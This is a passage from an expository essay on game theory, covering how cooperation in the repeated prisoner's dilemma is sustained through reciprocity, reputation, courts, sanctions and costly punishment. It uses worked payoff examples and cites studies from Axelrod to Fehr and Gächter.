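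| δ | Expected number of rounds | Gain if Bill cooperates | Cost if he defects | Least belief that he will cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $0 | $1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | $0.44 | $1 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | $1 | $1 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | $4 | $1 | 1/5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $16 | $1 | 1/17 |

At 0.5 cooperation is an equilibrium, but Rose has to be certain that Bill will cooperate. At 0.9 she can put the odds that he will defect at sixteen to one and still expect to lose nothing, on average, by cooperating. The figures are the same if the cooperative strategy is tit-for-tat, because both strategies produce the same moves against a constant defector and when two cooperative players meet.

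The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the grim trigger condition, which assumes that the other player cooperates, but it matters a great deal when that is in doubt. If cooperating alone cost Rose $5, so that S was −5 instead of 0, the equilibrium threshold would still be 0.5. But the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.8, and at δ = 0.6 she would need to be 86 per cent confident that Bill would cooperate. A rule that limits what people lose by trusting someone who cheats can therefore increase cooperation without changing the temptation to cheat.

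Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) found that always defecting risk-dominates cooperation in a significant share of the cases where cooperation is an equilibrium, including some in which two competing firms collude. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a set of axioms to derive a stricter threshold than the one at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, obtained the same value by weighing cooperation against the safety of always defecting. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, showed that above this threshold there is also a cooperative equilibrium that survives small disturbances to the payoffs and imperfect observation of moves. In that equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise after anything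 else.

The agreement is encouraging, but no threshold of this kind follows from self-interest alone. The even odds in Harsanyi and Selten's criterion are a convention for a player who knows nothing about the other, and people usually know something. They may have talked, for example. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a different threshold for players who can communicate before they choose. Rose may also have heard that Bill is honest. If δ is 0.55, this reputation could raise her confidence that he will cooperate from 50 to 75 per cent and so change her choice, even though she is selfish and every payoff stays the same.

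### A known last round

So far nobody has known which round would be the last. Suppose instead that Rose and Bill know they will play exactly ten. The tenth round can't affect any later ones, so they face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so cooperating earns no later reward and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two selfish players who reason this way, and who know that the other does, defect from the start and end with $10 each instead of $30. Game theorists call this argument *backward induction*, and it works equally well for a thousand rounds.

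Backward induction needs a particular round at which both players know that defecting will pay, and each must know that the other has worked out the same round. A relationship can therefore be certain to end without the induction ruling out cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a shopkeeper and a customer who can be sure of making fewer than a trillion transactions, because the shopkeeper cannot serve more than one customer a second or live for a thousand years. If they were certain to stop at the trillionth, they could reason backwards from it, but real shopkeepers and customers have no such round in mind. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible again.

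Backward induction also requires the players to hold on to a strange belief. If Rose and Bill have somehow cooperated for eight rounds out of ten, each must still expect the other to reason as a perfectly selfish player would, though neither has done so yet. Nash thought that people could not reason back through a hundred moves. If so, players with limited powers of calculation may cooperate for most of a long game even without good character. Players who don't bother about very small gains may do the same, since cooperating until the last few rounds earns them only slightly less than the best possible plan.

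### A small chance of good character

Another explanation assumes that both players are fully rational but one is slightly unsure about the other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that Bill thinks Rose is selfish, except for a small probability *q* that she is a committed reciprocator who will play tit-for-tat to the end. Both know the number of rounds.

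With *n* rounds left, Bill could cooperate until Rose defects and then defect in every later round. If she is committed, he gets 3*n* dollars. If she is selfish, at worst he gets nothing in one round and $1 in each of the others. Compared with mutual defection, he expects to gain at least 2*qn* − (1 − *q*) dollars. When *q* is a tenth, this gain is positive with as few as five rounds left.

A selfish Rose sees the value of his doubt. Once she does something that a tit-for-tat player would never do, Bill knows that she is selfish, the backward induction takes hold, and both defect from then on. By defecting now she gains at most $5 over what she could have had from cooperating in this round. If she keeps up the act, Kreps and colleagues' calculation guarantees her at least 2*q*(*n* − 2) − 7 dollars more in the later rounds than mutual defection would bring. Keeping it up is therefore better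 whenever

2*q*(*n* − 2) − 7 > 5, or *n* > 6/*q* + 2.

When *q* is a tenth, Rose copies tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain, which in a game of a thousand rounds means at least the first 938. When *q* is one in a hundred, the threshold rises to 602 rounds. The threshold depends on *q* but not on the length of the game, so cooperation fills nearly all of a long enough game. In a game of seventy rounds, with *q* at a tenth, Rose is guaranteed to copy tit-for-tat only for the first eight, although Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose and she may well do so for longer.

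They also show that Bill doesn't need to have the doubt himself. Suppose Rose is selfish and Bill knows it, but Rose isn't sure that he knows. She plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits from cooperation too. Cooperation then lasts until near the end, even though nobody believes that Rose is a reciprocator, because she thinks Bill might believe it.

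It matters which kind of good character players suspect in each other. In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other "enjoys" mutual cooperation more than exploiting a cooperator. Rose had such scruples when she valued the $5 from cheating at only $2. This model also has an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds, but it has others in which they don't. A player with these scruples still wants to defect against a defector, so each player has to expect cooperation before offering it. If only one player thinks the other might have them, cooperation never starts. A small chance that a partner has such scruples can therefore make cooperation possible, whereas a small chance that a partner is committed to tit-for-tat ensures it in any sufficiently long game.

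A commitment to tit-for-tat that holds even in the last round is a form of virtue, so the result counts against the claim that structure alone is enough to sustain cooperation. Two of Kant's devils who knew each other to be devils, and knew the date of their last dealings, would cheat from the first day. Under the same rules, they might cooperate for years if one of them slightly suspected the other of being an honest dealer.

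Fudenberg and Maskin show, however, that different suspicions lead to different outcomes. In a long two-player game, a tiny probability that each player is the right kind of "crazy" can support any individually rational result. If Rose and Bill each suspected the other of stubbornly sticking to a pattern in which she always cooperates and he cooperates every second time, they could be stuck with that pattern for most of the game. Decency has no special place in the mathematics. Suspected decency leads to cooperation because people think some of their partners are decent, which the theory has to assume.

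The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unfortunate that cooperation should result from gaps in the players' knowledge rather than from some further ability. In a single game, Bill's belief that Rose may be a reciprocator can be false, and he may cooperate for hundreds of rounds with someone who has no scruples. But people who play many long games also see how they end. If every partner turned on Bill in the closing rounds, he would eventually stop believing in reciprocators. If one in ten kept cooperating for as long as he did, he would have good reason to put *q* at about a tenth, and the other nine would have good reason to imitate the partner who kept cooperating.

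## Reciprocity when players err or change partners

The calculations so far assume that Rose and Bill always make the move they intend, see each other's moves and keep the same partner. The tournaments that made tit-for-tat famous made the same assumptions. Much of the later work on reciprocity drops at least one of them, and tit-for-tat usually does worse as a result.

### Axelrod's tournaments

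Axelrod's first tournament drew 14 programs. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the same as in Rose and Bill's game. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, got the highest average score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the eight entries that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

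The second tournament was also open to readers of computer magazines, and its 63 programs included many whose authors had studied the first result. Axelrod no longer announced the length of the matches, which ran from 63 to 308 rounds, so nobody could plan to defect at the end. Tit-for-tat won again. He concluded that a program should not defect first, should retaliate promptly, should forgive, should not try to outdo its partner, and should be simple enough for others to understand. Tit-for-tat never defects more often than its partner, so it cannot outscore its partner in any match, but it won both tournaments by scoring fairly well with almost every program.

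*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reran the event 25,000 times with different random numbers to test how much the result depended on luck. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. Another 31 per cent went to a program by Otto Borufsen, which resembles tit-for-tat but can break cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem to move at random. The mix of entries favoured tit-for-tat, because the programs cooperated on 75 per cent of their moves and many entrants had designed theirs to get along with it after its earlier win. When the researchers mixed the original entries with 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the originals, in sixteenth place. Machine learning had produced eleven of the top sixteen.

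Tit-for-tat came only fourteenth out of fifty in the anniversary competition that most closely copied Axelrod's rules. In another anniversary competition, a team from Southampton entered more than half of the 223 programs. These programs used a coded sequence of opening moves to recognise one another, and then most of them let a single master program exploit them while they defected against everyone else. The master program won, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the exploited programs would soon die out in an evolving population.

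Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. They still recommend reciprocating and, when there are no errors, not defecting first. But they see no harm in being clever, advise players to be slightly envious, and suggest cooperating about as often as the other players do. Axelrod's lessons applied largely to the kind of population he studied, in which entrants had read his first report.

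### Mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button or forget what they promised. When the same researchers made one move in a hundred go wrong in Axelrod's second tournament, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten.

To see why, suppose that Rose and Bill both play tit-for-tat and each makes the wrong move one time in a hundred. They cooperate until one of them slips, which takes about fifty rounds on average. If Bill slips, they take turns defecting, just as they would after a deliberate defection, until one of them slips again. This second slip is equally likely to turn a defection into cooperation, so that both cooperate again, or to turn cooperation into defection, so that both defect. If both are defecting, the next slip makes them take turns again.

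Nearly every slip therefore moves the pair into or out of the alternating pattern, and each pattern lasts equally long on average. Over a long match they spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Alternating brings each of them 2.50 a round, so their average is

½ × 2.50 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes err do no better in the long run than two players who toss coins. This is true however small the error rate is, because rarer errors only delay the decline. A pair can ignore a one per cent error rate if they expect to play ten rounds together, but not if they expect to play a thousand. Grim trigger does even worse, since one error ends cooperation for good.

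One remedy is to forgive some defections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Per Molander with working out in 1985 how many can be forgiven safely. Suppose Rose always cooperates after Bill cooperates, and forgives each defection with probability *g*. If Bill always defects, he gets 5 when she forgives and 1 when she doesn't, an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is no better than the 3 he gets from cooperating if *g* is at most 1/2. If he defects every second round, he gets 5 when he defects and 3*g* on average when he cooperates. His average is (5 + 3*g*)/2, which is at most 3 only if *g* is at most 1/3. So Rose can safely forgive one defection in three. Game theorists call this strategy *generous tit-for-tat*. When two people use it, a slip leads to a feud that lasts three rounds on average, counting the slip, and costs them about $3 between them.

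A player using *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats their last move if it brought 5 or 3 and switches if it brought 1 or 0. Suppose Rose and Bill both use it and Bill defects by mistake. Rose gets 0 and switches to defecting, while Bill gets 5 and defects again. Both then get 1 and switch, so they are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake.

But the strategy is a poor defence against someone who always defects. It keeps trying cooperation every second round, so the defector gets 5 and 1 by turns, as *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains. Among players who earn R from one another, a defector does worse than they do only if

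R > (T + P)/2.

With Rose and Bill's payoffs, both sides equal 3. If the next round counts even slightly less than this one, the defector does better, because the 5 comes before the 1. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* gives the condition for a simpler game, in which a player who cooperates loses *c* and the partner gains *b*. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium in that game if *b* is at least twice *c*.

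| Strategy | Average per round when two players use it and slips are rare | Average per round that a constant defector gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | close to 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | close to 3 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | close to 3 | 3 |

The strategies that recover best from mistakes also give the most to defectors, so a population's best strategy depends on how many defectors it contains. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund illustrated this with two series of simulations in the early 1990s. In the first, strategies could react only to the partner's last move, and most runs ended in universal defection. But if a strategy very close to tit-for-tat was present at the start, it survived as a small minority until the defectors had nobody left to exploit, then spread, and then gave way to generous tit-for-tat. In the second series, strategies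 could also react to their own last move. Nine in ten runs ended in steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than nine-tenths of those. Nowak and Sigmund called that success unexpected in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993).

Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg (2007), in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, compared four strategies in finite populations whose members make mistakes. Selection favoured win-stay, lose-shift when the benefit of cooperation was above a critical value and constant defection when it was below. It never favoured tit-for-tat, but the presence of tit-for-tat lowered the critical value. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that errors, however rare, remove the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation when players respond only to their partner's last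 move, as tit-for-tat does, and never randomise. If players also remember their own last move, the advantage survives as long as errors are rare.

### Bad luck that looks like cheating

Tit-for-tat players know when the other person has defected, but often people see only a result that either cheating or bad luck could have produced. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a cartel whose members agree to limit their output but cannot observe one another's sales. The members see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, the firms respond to a price below a certain level with a price war of fixed length, then go back to limiting output.

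The same idea works for Rose and Bill. Suppose they value each round's payoff at 0.9 times the previous one's and learn about each round only from a report that both see. The report is bad 10 per cent of the time when both cooperate, and 70 per cent of the time when one defects. After a bad report, they both defect for a few rounds and then start again. Two rounds of defection are too few to deter cheating, but three are enough, because cheating then gains $2 now and costs about $2.35 in expected later income. In a long relationship, they cooperate for ten rounds on average before each three-round punishment, so they earn about $2.54 a round instead of $3.

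When the bad report arrives, both know that neither has cheated, because neither would have benefited from cheating. They still have to carry out the punishment, because if they excused bad luck, each could cheat and blame luck. The three bad rounds make their cooperation possible, though an outsider who saw them might think that two untrustworthy people had fallen out.

### Why reciprocators lose their guard

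Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat would spread and resist invasion. The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, once everybody uses it, any small group using another strategy does worse and dies out. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that no strategy without randomness passes this test.

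The simplest obstacle to reciprocity is newcomers who behave just like the natives. In a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, someone who always cooperates gets $3 in every round, and so does everyone else. Selection therefore favours neither strategy, and the number of unconditional cooperators can rise by chance. Suppose a few constant defectors then arrive and each pair plays ten rounds on average. A defector gets $50 from an unconditional cooperator and $14 from a tit-for-tat player, while any pairing without a defector gives each player $30. Defectors do better than the other players once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population.

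This bears on premise 3 of the argument for structure, that cooperators without protection do not last. The unconditional cooperators were protected because the reciprocators around them kept defectors out. But this protection worked so well that the ability to retaliate no longer brought any advantage, and the population gradually lost it. Repetition therefore makes reciprocity profitable but is not enough on its own to preserve it.

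Defectors do not last either. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, report that a sequence of mutants can undo every equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever its level of cooperation. In a population of constant defectors, for example, a player who defects first but then copies the partner does no worse than the rest, so such players can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, a tit-for-tat player can invade, because the two types alternate between cooperating and defecting and average 2.50 a round, while the existing players get 1 from each other. García and van Veelen therefore expect populations to cycle between cooperation and defection, however sophisticated their members are. Premise 3 is right that selection can destroy cooperation, but it omits that selection can also restore it.

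Mistakes do tit-for-tat a lot of harm, but they can also make a population more stable. When players sometimes defect by accident, those who never retaliate no longer behave like those who do, so selection can favor one type over the other. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd showed that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Constant defection also meets this condition, so although the result shows that lasting cooperation is possible, it doesn't show that it is likely.

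The length of the cooperative periods depends on the population. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations in which people imitate players with higher payoffs but sometimes pick a strategy at random. In populations of 100, cooperation often collapsed, typically because the reciprocators had become too lenient. In populations of 1,000, with strong selection and between 0.5 and 5 per cent of players picking at random in each generation, cooperation persisted nearly all the time, even when a cooperator gave up almost as much as the other player gained. A large population in which many players pick at random contains a variety of strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Earlier studies mostly looked at small populations in which players rarely picked at random, so they may have made cooperation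 look more fragile than it is.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a family of strategies, called *zero-determinant strategies*, that nobody had noticed in sixty years of work on the game. A player using one can impose a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. Suppose Bill wants to earn three dollars above the mutual-defection payoff for every dollar that Rose earns above it. He cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after she has exploited him, 7/26 after he has exploited her, and never after mutual defection. If Rose always defects, both average $1 a round. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) observes that Rose does best by always cooperating, which earns her $1.91 a round and Bill $3.73.

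Extortion of this kind works on a partner who adapts, but two extortioners playing each other both end up with a payoff of 1. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion cannot be the end point of evolution, although it can help cooperation get started. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) identified generous strategies in the same family, which ensure that either both players get the full reward or the generous player gets less than the partner. All but very small populations spent over a hundred times longer near the most robust of these strategies than would be expected by chance. A generous zero-determinant strategy also came first when the researchers who reran Axelrod's second tournament added a set of zero-determinant strategies and their rivals.

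Evidence from people is divided. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment in which people cooperated with extortionate programs only half as often as with generous ones, so the generous programs earned higher payoffs. In the newer study, the extortionate programs did better. The theory also has a gap. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) points out that earlier work on games without discounting took for granted that long-run averages converge.

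### Strangers

All of these strategies depend on meeting the same partner again. In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), the physicist Alexandre Morozov describes a model he built with Alexander Feigel, in which agents only need to recognise what group a partner belongs to. They can cooperate with some groups and cheat others, and cooperation emerges without reputation scores. Cooperation goes in cycles in this model as well, because new mutants eventually displace even a dominant group whose members treat one another well.

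Cooperation may be possible even if nobody recognises anybody. In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori studied a community whose members meet at random and know only what has happened in their own games. Each member cooperates until someone defects against them, then defects against everyone, so a single defection spreads. In a community of a thousand, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, and after twelve rounds about 98 per cent of people are defecting. Whoever defects first gains $2 a round until they start meeting other defectors. With Rose and Bill's payoffs, defecting first is a mistake only if δ is above about 0.93, compared with 0.5 in a fixed pair using grim trigger.

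The threat also has to be credible. A patient person who has just been cheated might prefer to keep cooperating to avoid hastening the collapse. Kandori avoided this problem by assuming that anyone who cooperates with a defector loses a lot, so people who expect to meet defectors want to defect too. Two years later Glenn Ellison showed that a community can sustain cooperation without this assumption if it adjusts the severity of the punishment. But Kandori's basic scheme breaks down when people make mistakes. If each of a thousand people defects by mistake once in a thousand rounds on average, someone will set off a new spread of defection in nearly two rounds out of three.

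### Reputation

Communities do better if people hear about each other's conduct. If Rose helps Bill, Carol may hear about it and help Rose. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*. Suppose everybody cooperates except with partners they know to have cheated, and that a partner knows Bill's record with probability *q*. If Bill has cheated before and keeps cheating, he gets 1 from partners who know his record and 5 from those who don't, an average of 5 − 4*q*. Honest people get 3, so Bill does worse than they do if *q* is above 1/2. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), the same expression as for grim trigger, with the chance of being recognised in place of the chance of another round.

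Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, describe the *donation game*, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner *b*. There T is *b*, R is *b* − *c* and P is 0, so the condition becomes

*q* > *c*/*b*.

If a person gives up 1 unit to do a favour worth 4 to the recipient, reputation can sustain cooperation when people know their partner's record more than a quarter of the time.

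In 1998 Nowak and Sigmund proposed *image scoring*, in which a person's score rises with every favour given and falls with every favour refused. This is unfair to people who refuse to help known cheats. If Rose refuses to help one, her own score drops, and Carol may then refuse to help her. Suppose a favour takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 4 to the recipient, and Rose's next partner knows her record with probability 0.8. By refusing the cheat, Rose keeps 1 unit but loses 3.2 in expected help. If she is selfish, she will help the cheat to protect her reputation. If everyone does the same, cheats lose nothing, and the system no longer deters cheating.

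The economist Robert Sugden had already described a better rule in 1986. Under this rule, called *standing*, people lose their good name only by refusing someone who has a good name.

| What Rose does | New record under image scoring | New record under standing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps someone in good standing | better | good |
| Refuses someone in good standing | worse | bad |
| Refuses someone in bad standing | worse | good |

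Rose can now refuse a cheat without harming herself, so she has no reason to protect him. But to judge her refusal, Carol needs to know whom Rose refused and what standing that person had, which depends in turn on whom that person had refused. If Carol wrongly believes the cheat was honest, she will put Rose in bad standing, and others who know better will disagree with Carol about how to treat Rose. Christian Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that rules of this type, which work well when everyone shares the same information, can sustain much less cooperation when people judge privately and sometimes make mistakes.

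### Somebody to keep the records

A central record removes these disagreements. In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast used this idea to explain how merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs could trade with strangers from distant towns, with no state to enforce their contracts. The private judges of the *law merchant*, a body of commercial custom, could not send anyone to prison. In the model, traders can pay a judge a small fee before a deal to find out whether the other party has an unpaid judgment. A trader who paid the fee and is then cheated can complain to the judge, who awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the unpaid judgment.

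Suppose the fee is $0.25, damages are $3, and δ is 0.9. A trader who cheats gets $5 but keeps only $2 after paying damages, less than the $3 from honest trade. Refusing to pay would save him $3, but later partners would ask the judge about him and defect. He would then get $1 from each deal instead of $2.75, a total expected loss of $15.75. He would therefore pay the damages, and since he can foresee this, he doesn't cheat.

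The rule that only traders who have paid the fee can complain is essential. If nobody ever cheats, asking about a partner seems a waste of money, and each trader would like others to pay for the system that keeps everyone honest. But traders who skip the fee cannot claim damages, so partners can cheat them without consequences. Even selfish traders therefore pay. The judge could still demand bribes for a clean record, but in an extension of the model, the prospect of losing future fees can keep him honest.

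A record of people's past behavior can't deter cheating if they can abandon it by changing their names. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined this problem in 2001, when online traders could do so almost for free. If a community treats newcomers as well as established members, Rose can cheat every day under a different name. No punishment can make her worse off than a newcomer, so the community has to treat newcomers badly to deter her. Suppose established members defect against every new name in its first round, and the newcomer has to cooperate anyway. If Rose cheats and changes her name, she gets 5 now and 0 in the next round, instead of 3 in each. The loss deters her if δ is at least 2/3.

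Honest newcomers suffer the same loss, and Friedman and Resnick showed that a significant part of it remains in every equilibrium while new names are free. Charging for names can deter cheats without wasting what newcomers could have earned together, because somebody receives the money. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor honest trader. Friedman and Resnick's other proposal was for a trusted intermediary to give each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym for a given community, using cryptography so that even the intermediary couldn't link names to people.

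## Sanctions and the question of who enforces them

Records and pseudonyms help people find out who has cheated, but a cheat loses nothing unless somebody acts on the information. The court that fined Rose and Bill caught every defector and cost nothing to run. Real courts miss many offences and convict some innocent people, and their judges and officers have interests of their own.

### How large a fine has to be

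Suppose the court detects each defection with probability *q* and then imposes a fine *F*, whatever the other player did. If Bill cooperates, Rose expects T − *qF* from defecting and R from cooperating. If he defects, she expects P − *qF* from defecting and S from cooperating. Cooperating is at least as good in both cases when *qF* is no smaller than either T − R or P − S. With their payoffs these differences are 2 and 1, so the condition is

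*qF* ≥ 2.

A court that catches one defector in four needs a fine of at least $8, and a court that catches one in twenty needs $40. This assumes that fines don't change how people feel about cheating, but sometimes they do.

Detection also costs money. Suppose the court inspects a share *q* of all moves, and each inspection costs *k* dollars and always reveals whether a player defected. If the fine *F* is just large enough to deter defection, *q* is 2/*F*, and inspections cost 2*k*/*F* per player per round. Mutual cooperation is worth $2 a round more to each player than mutual defection, so the court is worth having if *k* is less than *F*. A larger fine makes the court cheaper to run because it can inspect less often. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that heavy fines for a few offenders can deter as well as light fines for many, at a lower cost.

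But nobody can pay more than they own. If Bill has only $5, the court must catch him at least 40 per cent of the time. Large fines also do more damage when the court makes mistakes. If it fines cooperators with probability *w*, the condition becomes

(*q* − *w*)*F* ≥ 2.

When *q* is 1/4 and *w* is 1/20, the minimum fine is $10, and at that level an honest player loses an average of 50 cents a round. When *w* is 1/8, the minimum fine is $16 and the average loss is $2 a round. Unless the court gives the money back, honest players are then no better off than if everyone defected.

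### The second-order free-rider problem

In a group without a court, the members have to do the punishing themselves. In the four-player public goods game, each token in the project pays 0.4 to everyone. Suppose each player can also pay 1 token to take 3 tokens away from someone else. A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 compared with contributing them, and it costs the others 4 tokens in total to cancel that gain.

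Suppose one player keeps everything and the other three contribute everything. Each contributor has 24 tokens before any punishment. If two of them spend 2 tokens each to punish the free rider, they end with 22 each, while the third, who leaves the punishing to them, still has 24.

Punishment creates a *second-order free-rider problem*. Someone who contributes but never punishes earns as much as a punisher when nobody free rides, and more when somebody does. In a single round, selfish players therefore won't punish, and without a credible threat of punishment they won't contribute either. *When Punishment Pays* describes the evolutionary version, in which contributors who don't punish should displace those who do, after which cooperation declines. The group could punish people who fail to punish, but doing so also lowers the punisher's earnings, so players have the same reason to leave it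 to others.

### Enforcers who are themselves watched

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his 2007 Nobel lecture. Economists who design rules usually list the moves players are allowed to make, but Hurwicz pointed out that people can also make illegal moves, such as bribing the referee. A rule works only if people have reason to follow it in the larger game that includes those moves. Randall Calvert and Avner Greif, among others, treat an institution as an equilibrium of that larger game. Judges and police officers are players too, and they do their jobs because of how they expect everyone else to behave.

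Suppose an officer catches Bill defecting. Bill would pay a bribe of up to $8 to escape an $8 fine. The officer earns *x* dollars a round more than she could elsewhere and values each round's pay at 0.9 times the previous round's. If she takes a bribe, there is a 50% chance that someone discovers it and she loses her job. Taking the bribe therefore costs her 4.5*x* dollars in expected future pay, so she stays honest if *x* is at least $1.78. If the fine were $40, *x* would have to be at least $8.89. Heavier fines save money on inspections but make it more expensive to keep officers honest.

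Whoever has to dismiss a corrupt officer also needs a reason to do it. This doesn't require an endless chain of enforcers, because people can enforce rules on one another. Greif's best-known example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who relied on agents in distant ports. If an agent cheated one merchant, the others refused to hire him. Even a merchant who had lost nothing saved money by refusing to hire a capable agent who had cheated someone else, as long as he expected the other merchants to refuse too. An agent whom nobody else would employ had less future work to lose, so he would want higher pay to stay honest.

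Expulsion can work in a similar way. David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen showed in 1989 that if a group can ostracise defectors, selfish players can cooperate in every round but the last, even when they know how long the game will be. Fehr and Gächter point out that ostracism in this model is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium, so selfish players are willing to carry it out.

These models show how enforcement can last, but not how it starts. If every merchant expects the others to hire cheats, a merchant gains nothing by boycotting them, and if everyone expects officers to take bribes, nobody bothers to report one. Hurwicz allowed that the chain of enforcers could also end with a guard who enforces the rule out of conviction and so doesn't need watching.

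### Sharing the cost of punishment

Karl Sigmund and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2010. In their model, people can pay into a punishment fund before the game begins, much as taxpayers support a police force before anyone commits a crime. Everyone can see at once who hasn't paid into the fund, whereas people who would leave the punishing to other individuals can't be identified until somebody cheats. The fund can also fine those who haven't paid, and if the levy is 1 token, a fine of slightly more than 1 token is enough. In the simulations, funds replaced individual punishment only if they also fined people who contributed to the project but not to the fund. Laboratory groups have shown the same pattern, although individual punishment proved more stable than the theory predicts. The disadvantage of a fund is that people have to keep paying for it even when there is nobody to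 punish.

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles suggested in the same year that punishers coordinate. In their model, people signal at a small cost that they are willing to punish, and punish only if enough others have signalled too. In the four-player game, a player who acts alone pays 4 tokens to punish a free rider. If the free rider contributes everything in the next round, the punisher gets 8 tokens from that contribution. Punishing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least one in two. If three players share the cost, a chance of one in six is enough. If they punish only when all three agree, none of them can leave the punishing to the other two.

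Punishers can spread in this model even when they are rare, because a punisher without allies bears only the burden of signaling. But a selfish person could signal and then not help punish.

### People who punish at a loss

Some people may also punish because they care about what the free rider did. Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to isolate this motive. They had 112 students in Zurich play the public goods game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. After seeing everyone's contribution, players could assign one another points, each of which reduced the recipient's income for that round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30.

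In some sessions the groups stayed together, and in others the computer formed new ones every round. Everybody knew which round was the last, and nobody could trace another player's contributions from one round to the next. Selfish players who reasoned backwards from the last round would therefore never punish or contribute.

| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
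|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without it. Players in these groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of their income to punishment, and most people who were punished contributed more in the next round.

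Fehr and Gächter ran further sessions in which no two people met twice, to check whether a few players in the changing groups had punished in the hope of meeting the same person again. The results were very similar, and players punished even in the final round. A follow-up published in 2002, also without repeat meetings, again found that contributions rose with punishment and fell without it. If a free rider began contributing more after being punished, the benefit went entirely to people who had not paid for the punishment.

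Anyone who pays to punish others cooperates in the second-order dilemma at a net loss, so the motive is a virtue as defined at the start, though it may not feel like one. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. They asked other students to imagine meeting a player who had given 2 francs when the rest of the group gave between 14 and 18. The students' anger averaged 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 when the rest had given only 3 to 7 francs.

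The argument for structure therefore still relies on somebody having the character to enforce the rules, though it may not require much. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which even a minority of fair-minded people can enforce full cooperation if they can punish. Without punishment, a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating.

Punishment was also expensive. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less than groups that could not. Fixed groups with punishment had moved ahead of those without it by the fourth round, but changing groups took until the ninth. By the tenth, the gain was about 20 per cent in fixed groups and 10 per cent in changing groups.

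### Punishing people who contribute

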